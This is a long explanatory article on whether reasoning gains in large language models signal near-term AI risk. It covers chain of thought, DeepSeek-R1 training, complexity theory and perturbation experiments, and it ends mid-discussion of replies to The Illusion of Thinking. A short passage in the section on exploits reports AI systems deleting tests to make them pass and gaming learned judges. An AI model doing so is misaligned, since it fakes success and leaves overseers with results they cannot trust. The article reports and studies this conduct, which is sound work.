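# Reasoning in large language models as evidence of near-term AI risk

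## What reasoning is, and how it is used as evidence of risk

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since late 2024 the leading models have become far better at problems that take several steps, each building on earlier ones, such as competition mathematics, programming and planning. Forecasters often cite this progress as a sign that dangerous AI is near. Others don't draw that conclusion from the same test scores, either because they doubt the scores reflect an ability to reason or because they think the danger depends on something else.

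In this debate, reasoning means reaching an answer through several steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Suppose a meeting ends at 3:40, the station is a 25-minute walk away, trains leave on the hour and the half hour, and the ride takes 50 minutes. To find the arrival time, one has to work out that the walk ends at 4:05, that the next train leaves at 4:30, and that it arrives at 5:20. Someone who wrongly calculates that the walk ends at 3:55 will choose the 4:00 train and answer 4:50, even if the other steps are correct. The term "reasoning" describes behaviour and doesn't imply understanding or consciousness. It does imply something about how the answer was produced, and much of the dispute starts there, because a program that had seen this puzzle in training could print 5:20 without taking any of the steps.

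### From predicting text to writing out steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Pre-training is the stage that takes the most computing. The model processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is poor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

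A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer the train question at once, all three steps must happen inside that fixed amount. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer, and it loosens the limit: once "4:05" stands in the text, it is part of the input for every later token. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered directly gave "sugar cube" and supplied a justification for every line of the riddle. A model that wrote out its reasoning tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before it settled on the bean. (Whether such text is a faithful account of what produced the answer is a separate matter.)

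At first, people got language models to write out their reasoning mostly by asking, with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write long reasoning before it answers. They do this mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted according to a reward. In the older form, the reward came from people's ratings of which reply they preferred. For reasoning models, it comes mainly from answers that a program can check. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop: the model receives a question and writes several candidate solutions, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and an update makes the successful solutions more likely and the failures less likely.

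The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually full account of how this goes in practice. Its engineers took a model fresh from pre-training and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple rule rewarded a correct final answer and the use of the required format, and nobody graded the reasoning in between. The training then compared each attempt with its siblings:

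$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly the update pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the format reward, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each right attempt and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the shortage of reward as especially severe in domains or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

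Over 10,400 such training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human entrant. The written reasoning grew longer during training, although no rule rewarded length, and it came to include checking and changes of approach. This first version, R1-Zero, did well on graduate-level science questions, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended factual questions. DeepSeek-AI attributed this to the narrow training and added further stages on other material to produce R1, the model it offered to users. In this early case, skill at checkable problems did not automatically carry over to all other tasks.

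OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. By the end of 2025, nearly every other major laboratory had its own, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *2025: The year in LLMs* (2025). Developers have also widened the range of checkable tasks they train models on. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of training on checkable rewards that covers mathematics, office work, web search, software engineering and the use of a computer terminal. Part of the improvement from reasoning comes after training, from letting the model write for longer when someone uses it. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares successive Claude models and estimates very roughly that the training and the longer writing contribute about equally.

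### Harnesses, benchmarks and exploits

By itself, a model only produces text. A harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and context. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and lets the model try again. Many people call this a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of confusion over the two words. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also use the term "evaluation harness" for the separate system that sets tasks and grades them. An AI agent is a model in a harness that pursues a goal with little supervision. A good harness can help a model succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail, so an agent's test results reflect both the model and the harness.

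A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Most of the numbers in this debate come from benchmarks, but they can mislead. The training data may contain test items or close relatives of them, a problem called contamination. A test may also have weak construct validity, meaning that it is a poor measure of the ability it is said to measure. Finally, ability in these systems is jagged, which means it is high on some tasks and low on others that seem similar or easier to people. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

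A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in another rule-governed system, that someone could abuse. An exploit is a working way of using the flaw to get a result the designers did not intend. For example, an online shop has a vulnerability if its order form accepts negative quantities. A customer could exploit it by ordering one television and minus nine pairs of headphones, which would bring the bill down to almost nothing. AI systems sometimes exploit flaws in their own instructions, for example by deleting tests when told to make them all pass. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which means meeting the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not want. DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to judge R1-Zero's answers because it had seen that when a neural network does the judging, models learn to game it during training.

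### Two arguments from ability to danger

The more familiar argument is that language models' high reasoning scores are evidence of general intelligence, and that general intelligence would make them dangerous. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform well across most tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones.

1. Language models score highly on problems that need several dependent steps.
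2. The scores reflect a real ability to reason, one that also works on problems unlike those in training.
3. Systems with that ability will become competent at most intellectual tasks within a few years, through more training, more computing and better harnesses.
4. Broadly competent systems would be dangerous, because people could turn them to harmful ends or because the systems would take harmful actions themselves, and existing safeguards would not reliably stop either.

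Each step in this argument can fail even if the earlier ones hold. High scores could come from test questions that appeared in the training data, or from shortcuts that a particular test rewards. A real ability to reason could remain strongest where answers are easy to check and improve slowly in management, diplomacy or laboratory work. Even a broadly competent system could do limited harm if dangerous projects need materials, money or access that a text-producing system lacks.

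A different argument concerns narrow and mediocre systems rather than general intelligence. Narrow systems are competent in one domain and weak or useless elsewhere. Mediocre systems, such as small, cheap language models, are well below the best available in overall ability.

1. In some domains, competence in that domain alone is enough to do serious harm.
2. A narrow or mediocre system can reach that competence, especially if it is cheap enough to run many thousands of times.
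3. Such systems exist or soon will, and people who would misuse them can get hold of them, or else the systems run with enough access to do damage unprompted.
4. Defenders will not adapt quickly enough to absorb the additional attacks or accidents.

*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025), made a version of this case about cost. A human fraudster needs hours or days of research to write an email that convincingly imitates a victim's bank or employer, so criminals reserve the effort for rich targets. A language model could do the research in minutes for a tiny fraction of the price, and the price of running models had fallen about a hundredfold in three years. None of this requires a system cleverer than the fraudster. Carlini ordered other harms by the level of ability they need: fraud at scale needs little more than the models of March 2025,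 mass surveillance needs slightly better ones, mass unemployment needs considerably better ones, and human extinction needs systems that outdo people at nearly everything. He deliberately set aside the case of models that find unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, because he thought everyone would agree it was bad. That case has since become central to the argument, and its defence depends on whether many cheap attempts help more than broad intelligence in the search for exploits.

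Proof that language models only recombine familiar material would badly damage the argument through general intelligence, but it would barely weaken Carlini's, since fraudulent emails are familiar material. Carlini's argument also reaches a more modest conclusion, because a mediocre system that writes good fraudulent emails gives no reason to expect a machine that escapes human control.

### Near-term harm, by people and by models

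"Near-term" means the next few years and includes harm from models already released. This matters because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and its safeguards are easier to remove than those of a model kept on the company's servers.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model helps cause. Showing that a model adds to misuse requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at the task with the model than without it. A model that only repeats what any search engine would find provides little uplift. A model can also act harmfully without a malicious user. An agent might damage a system by mistake, pursue a legitimate goal by means nobody wanted, or, in the extreme case, operate outside anyone's control. For this kind of harm, the system must have the ability to cause it, a tendency to act that way, and enough access for the action to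 matter. A high score in mathematics is not evidence of the tendency or the access.

Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. They also judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The evidence for misuse was much stronger than the evidence for loss of control, although Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe the misuse was.

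### Why generality mattered to forecasts

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (eggsyntax, 2024), a LessWrong post from June 2024, argues that the timeline to dangerous general AI depends on whether language models are capable of general reasoning. It defines this as careful step-by-step thought together with the ability to apply it in new situations. If language models cannot do this, and neither larger models nor better harnesses make up for it, then dangerous general AI requires at least one more major breakthrough. For example, eggsyntax finds it hard to imagine a system staging a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting with its co-conspirators. If no such barrier exists, forecasts like Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which extended existing trends to AI that does the work of AI researchers by 2027, become much more plausible.

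In the post, eggsyntax found three pieces of evidence for a barrier most persuasive. First, models did badly at Blocksworld, a classic planning exercise about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, and almost completely failed when researchers replaced the ordinary words with unrelated ones. Second, they did badly at planning trips and scheduling meetings. Third, they did badly at ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles by François Chollet, who held that language models match patterns from their vast training data and cannot solve anything truly new. eggsyntax was unsure how to interpret this evidence, and put a 65% probability on the existing approach, with tools and harnesses, getting as far as original AI research.

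Even then, there was a more optimistic interpretation, which eggsyntax credits to the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Perhaps the models could reason but made mistakes too often. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the model corrects no mistakes, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. A 15-step task then succeeds 46% of the time at 95% reliability per step, and 90% of the time at 99.3%. On this view, a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

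The evidence for a barrier soon weakened. A reader pointed out almost immediately that the scheduling paper was full of errors. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners*, a follow-up from November 2024, eggsyntax reported results for o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, up from a previous best of 57.6%, and 52.8% of the disguised ones, up from 4.3%. On ARC-AGI it scored 21.2%, against 9% for its predecessor GPT-4o. The estimate for original AI research rose to 80%.

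Language models have continued to improve at planning. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) found that Gemini-3-flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged about 97% on four sets of planning problems, including disguised blocks, without special help. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new and much harder tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and used a program to check every proposed plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them. The best conventional planning program solved 234, but it typically took seconds on a single processor core, whereas the language model needs a cluster of specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string. GPT-3.5, which is several generations older, solved none even with the original names.

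Looking back in December 2025, eggsyntax still held that generality matters for forecasts but largely withdrew the doubt about whether models have it. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on the original ARC-AGI, the score required for the contest's grand prize. The prize was still unclaimed when the organisers, ARC Prize (2025), reported that year's results, and closed commercial models were not eligible. On the index page for the series of posts, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax gives an 80% chance that language models and their reasoning successors will come to do most intellectual tasks as well as most people, provided progress continues as expected.

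This history is a strong reason to distrust any argument that infers a permanent limit from a current failure. It is weaker support for the positive case, because blocks and visual puzzles have clear rules and answers that a program can check, and training on checkable answers should help most with problems like these. A skeptic can accept all these results and still ask how far they extend to work without answers that can be checked. Part of the difficulty, as eggsyntax concedes, is that nobody has a good account of which problems count as unlike the training data.

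### Which evidence bears on which premise

In the argument through general intelligence, benchmarks directly support only the first premise, that scores are high. The claim that the scores reflect a real ability needs other support. Theory can show whether a model could in principle reason by producing text step by step, but not whether any particular model has learned to. Controlled experiments can test a particular model by changing the names or the size of a familiar problem, which should affect a model that recalls answers differently from one that reasons. Researchers also look for the reasoning steps themselves in a model's written reasoning and internal workings. The claim that models will be broadly competent within a few years concerns long tasks, where a system must sustain a chain of work, and open research problems, where it must find an answer that is not in its training data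 because nobody has found it yet.

The argument that one dangerous domain is enough draws on a mostly separate body of evidence. Experiments on finding and exploiting software flaws test whether narrow or mediocre systems can reach the necessary skill level, and at what cost. Trials with people measure uplift, and records of real use show whether attackers use the skill and whether defenders keep pace. These trials and records also bear on the last premise of the argument through general intelligence, the step from competence to harm, which no reasoning score can establish.

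## Theory: what step-by-step computation makes possible

Theorists study whether a language model could reason in principle by treating it as an idealised computer and proving which problems it can solve. For some problems, a model that answers immediately will fail once the input is long enough, while a model that writes out its steps need not.

### Why answering at once has a limit

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text collects information from earlier positions through an operation called attention, then processes it. All positions do this at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no layers. In a network with 80 layers, the longest chain of dependent operations is 80 layers long regardless of the prompt's length.

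Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them. Working out where each cup ends up by following the list in order takes one step per instruction, and each step depends on the one before. A faster method merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, since two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one. A thousand instructions become 500, then 250, and after about ten rounds only one is left. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a model's number of layers is fixed.

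*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the precise version of this argument. It uses a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using simple gates that include one for majority votes. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided the number of digits in its arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Multiplication is in TC⁰. The cups problem is outside it unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, which few theorists believe but nobody has ruled out. Nobody has even proved that any problem ordinary computers solve efficiently is outside TC⁰, so the limit rests on a conjecture.

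### What written steps add

Each token the model writes feeds into its next pass through the layers, so a hundred tokens allow a chain of operations about a hundred times as long as a single pass. In the cups example, the model can write down the arrangement after each instruction, so each pass has to apply only one instruction.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the computational power a transformer gains from step-by-step reasoning depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$.

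If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length $n$, with ten steps or a small multiple of ten for a thousand tokens, the model gains little. It can solve at most the problems in L, which need only enough working memory to store a few counters or positions in the input. Under standard conjectures, it still cannot tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where so few steps would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta give a tighter upper bound, TC⁰ itself, for the usual form of attention.

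With a number of steps proportional to $n$, a transformer can recognise every regular language. These are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide in one reading of the input. The five-cup problem is one of them, because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements. With this many steps, a transformer can recognise only context-sensitive languages, which are roughly the problems that need no more working memory than the input itself takes up.

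Polynomial growth means the number of steps is at most some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Transformers that take that many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include finding routes, solving systems of linear equations and the problems that most everyday algorithms solve. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical.

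The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. The text the transformer writes serves as the memory, and each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, attention adds up the earlier moves to get the current position, then looks up the last symbol written there.

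Step-by-step computation lets a transformer solve more problems because the extra tokens carry intermediate results. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a transformer given blank extra tokens, all fixed in advance, can still solve only TC⁰ problems.

More recent work examines how many steps problems require. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that letting the number of steps grow even slightly faster, as $n^{1.01}$ instead of $n$, makes additional problems solvable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, with a simplified attention that looks at one earlier token at a time, many algorithmic problems need a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), these problems include multiplication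 and finding a median.

### How errors compound, and what checking does

These proofs concern an ideal transformer that never makes mistakes, unlike real models. By the $p^n$ rule, with $n$ now the number of steps, a model that is 99% reliable at each step completes a hundred steps correctly only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and a thousand steps almost never. The rule assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented an argument of this kind on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means producing text token by token).

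The same formula lies behind Douglas and Bricken's more hopeful view. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it round to ask how long a task a model can finish with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the figure is about 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

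Checking has a similar effect. Suppose each attempt at a step is right 99% of the time, and a checker catches nine errors in ten and never rejects correct work. Then 0.9% of attempts are wrong and caught, and the model tries those again. Only 0.1% are wrong and slip through. The chance that a step ends up right is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.001} \approx 0.999$$

and a hundred steps now succeed about 90% of the time. The price is less than one extra attempt, on average, over the whole task. The decay has not gone away, because a thousand steps still succeed only about 36% of the time, but it sets in ten times later.

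### "Faith and Fate" and what happened next

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known theoretical case for pessimism and backed it with experiments. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it became nearly perfect on the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions did not fix this. The partial calculations needed for a problem had usually appeared more often in the training data when a model answered correctly than when it did not. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching remembered pieces of calculations and had not learned a general procedure.

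Their main theorem concerns a task that applies the same operation over and over. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step, and let $c$ be the highest chance that a calculation that has already gone wrong lands back on the right value. The probability $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps then satisfies

$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

and as $n$ grows, the ceiling on $s_n$ approaches $c/(c+\varepsilon)$. Dziri and colleagues took $c$ to be far smaller than $\varepsilon$, because an operation that starts from a wrong number will produce the right one only by luck. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $c$ at 0.01%, the ceiling is about 1%.

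The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption about $c$, which fits a model that never rechecks its earlier steps. If a model rereads its work and has a 9% chance at each step of correcting an earlier mistake, the ceiling is 90%, however long the task. Training can produce this kind of recovery, as the self-checking in DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed.

Multiplication has since become much less of an obstacle. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplication problems right to 15 significant digits at its maximum reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimum. Other models of the time gained less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from 20.6% to 42.2%. This is strong evidence against the claim in *Faith and Fate* that step-by-step solutions could not overcome the problem. It is more consistent with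 that paper's practical advice to add planning modules and methods that let a model refine its output. However, multiplication is unusually easy to recheck, and $c$ could still be small in work where mistakes are hard to notice.

### Where independence fails

Both $p^n$ and the calculation with a checker assume that errors at different steps are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of common words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the models' earlier answers to control how many past mistakes were in each model's history. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models didn't have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

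For a model with this weakness, $p^n$ is too optimistic. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays almost perfect up to a certain length and then falls to zero faster than $p^n$ predicts. In other settings the formula is too pessimistic. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so counting every token as a risky step greatly exaggerates the chance of error.

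Dependence between errors matters most for checking. A second attempt is useful if it goes wrong in different places than the first. If the same model does the work and checks it, it may miss an error for the same reason it made it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far checking can go when errors are mostly unrelated. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and single models had tended to break down after a few hundred. Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for each move and repeated the call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

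$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all million moves without a mistake, and a lead of four gives 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run, the model's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough for the system to finish the puzzle without an error.

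The model was gpt-4.1-mini, which is small and cheap and has no reasoning training. This supports part of the argument about mediocre systems, because it shows that a weak model in a good harness can be extremely reliable over a long task. But Meyerson and colleagues had supplied the strategy in the prompt and divided the task into single moves. They also had to discard overlong and badly formatted answers, which tended to come with repeated mistakes on the same move. Voting works only where the right answer is the most common one, because extra votes make the most common answer more likely to win even when it is wrong.

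### What a model can express and what it learns

In theory, autoregressive models with enough steps can carry out any efficient algorithm. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* rightly concludes from this that nobody can rule out general reasoning in language models from their design alone, but that training may still not produce it. Merrill and Sabharwal attach the same caveat to their own proofs.

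Models can fail in practice at problems well within the theoretical limit of what they can compute without written steps. Multiplication, for example, is in TC⁰, so in principle it needs no written steps. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that while most models could do over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing anything down, even frontier models could not do five-digit ones.

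Researchers have recently begun to prove when training finds the right steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle in which two chains of arrows are jumbled together and the model must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. A very simple transformer can do this by following the arrows one at a time. If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, rewarding only the final answer leads the model to this method, and it then handles longer chains too. Without such easy examples, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. This is a more formal version of the problem that DeepSeek's method has with questions on which all 16 attempts fail.

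A model can also learn the wrong steps. In the simplified setting of *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026), training reinforces an operation at a particular step if the model is more likely to reach the correct final answer when it chooses that operation than when it doesn't, and suppresses the operation if the model is less likely to. For example, a model that works out the carry correctly in a long addition but usually misuses it afterwards may score better by leaving the carry out. The reward then teaches it to drop a correct step. Whether training succeeds therefore depends on how good the model already is, as well as on the problem.

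The formal limits apply to inputs of unbounded length and assume that every answer must be correct, whereas real models have a maximum input length and can be useful without being perfect. The pairing method needs only about ten rounds for a thousand cup instructions, which might well fit into a large model's layers. A model with tools can also write and run a program to do the long calculation. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field. The difference between formal limits and practical ability is especially important for risk, because someone trying to break into a computer system needs a method that works on that system, and a proof that the method fails on some other input offers no protection.

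## Controlled experiments that change the problem

A model that solves the train puzzle by following its steps should still solve it when the walk is longer and the timetable is different. To test this, researchers take a problem that a model can solve, change something that shouldn't affect a solver who follows the logic, and measure how much accuracy falls.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition built on olympiad-style mathematics problems, uses typical changes. Without changing the answer, its organisers reword a problem, rename its variables or characters, move the same mathematics to a different subject, insert plausible but irrelevant information, or add typing errors. Other experiments change the rules so that the familiar answer becomes wrong, or lengthen the problem so that the same method takes more steps.

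### Changed rules, new questions and new numbers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested models on 11 tasks, each in a familiar and an unfamiliar version. The unfamiliar version of arithmetic, for example, used base nine instead of base ten. In base ten, 45 + 37 is 82, but in base nine, where carrying starts at nine, it is 83. The models, which *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) lists as GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2, did substantially worse on the unfamiliar versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. A separate check found that GPT-4 usually understood the altered rule, so confusion about the question doesn't explain the gap. In most cases, though, the models still did better than chance. They had some general ability at these tasks and relied on familiarity for the rest. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, so a gap of this kind isn't proof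 of recitation. All these models are older than the first reasoning models.

A second approach is to write new questions. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and by 2024 many researchers suspected that models had been trained on its questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on GSM8K with scores on GSM1k, about 1,200 new problems that people had written to match it in style and difficulty. Several families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to show larger gaps. The leading models of the time showed hardly any gap, so memorising the questions can't have been the main source of their high scores.

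*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that a program could fill with different names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions of the same question. It fell most, by up to 65%, when the question included one added clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, suppose a cook needs 12 eggs and has 5, two of them brown, and the question is how many more to buy. A solver who tries to use every number might also subtract the two brown eggs. The experiment shows a habit overriding the logic of a problem, although the habit is sensible in school arithmetic, where nearly every number in a question is needed.

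### How later models do on such tests

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* tested models on the same 100 problems in August 2026. Distracting text still made gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapse, but none of the other models did. The stronger models also handled most changes in wording and format. The 65% drop therefore applies to earlier and weaker models.

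Results on harder problems are less even. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. It also fell sharply for models with downloadable weights, reaching 0% for Qwen3 on some versions. Replacing words caused little trouble for any model. The downloadable models struggled mostly when the syntax was distorted or the text was encoded visually, and a model that fails there may be unable to read the problem rather than unable to solve it. The result for Claude is harder to explain, and it means that the robustness of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot be assumed of every leading model.

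Letting a model write code doesn't necessarily make it more robust. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a method in which the model translates each GSM-Symbolic problem into a short program and leaves the arithmetic to the computer. Of the methods it compared, this one was the least robust to new names and numbers. Modern models seldom get school arithmetic wrong, so using the computer prevents few errors. If the translation is wrong, the computer runs the wrong calculation anyway, whereas a model reasoning in ordinary language sometimes recovers from its mistake.

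The most worrying recent results come from experiments that add false information to a problem. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on multi-turn scientific tasks, with and without planted errors. GPT-5.6 got 96% of the clean tasks right, but its accuracy fell by 31 percentage points when a task rested on an invalid premise. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored slightly lower on the clean tasks but lost less accuracy. When the errors were in the data or the statistical evidence, every model lost between 34 and 53 points of accuracy, yet the measure of progress through the task fell by less than 4 points, because the models kept following the procedure and reached wrong results. By September 2026, strong models could largely handle changes to names and wording in simple problems, but false information in a task still misled them badly.

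### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known experiment of this kind changes a problem's length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues noted that reasoning models did worse on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics benchmark, than on the 2024 one, although human entrants had done better in 2025. The newer problems might have needed more reasoning, or the older ones might have leaked into the training data, and the scores alone couldn't show which explanation was right. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time.

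| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, $n$ disks | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping, $n$ checkers of each colour | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards only | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing, $n$ pairs | Ferry actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present | Roughly proportional to $n$ |
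| Blocks World, $n$ blocks | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long written reasoning, and between DeepSeek's reasoning-trained model R1 and its ordinary model V3. The accuracy tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each problem size, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then played the moves, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

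Shojaee and colleagues found three patterns, depending on puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and wrote far less. The reasoning models often found the right solution early but kept exploring wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were clearly ahead. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. This happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which take 255 moves, but in River Crossing the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

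As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers also put a solution algorithm into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the model supposedly only had to follow it, but the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them because devising a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out. They suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

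### The replies

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. One objection concerned the output limit of 64,000 tokens, which, at about ten tokens per move, has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk tower but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Apple's researchers removed towers of more than 12 disks from their revised version. But the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts in the revised comment that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

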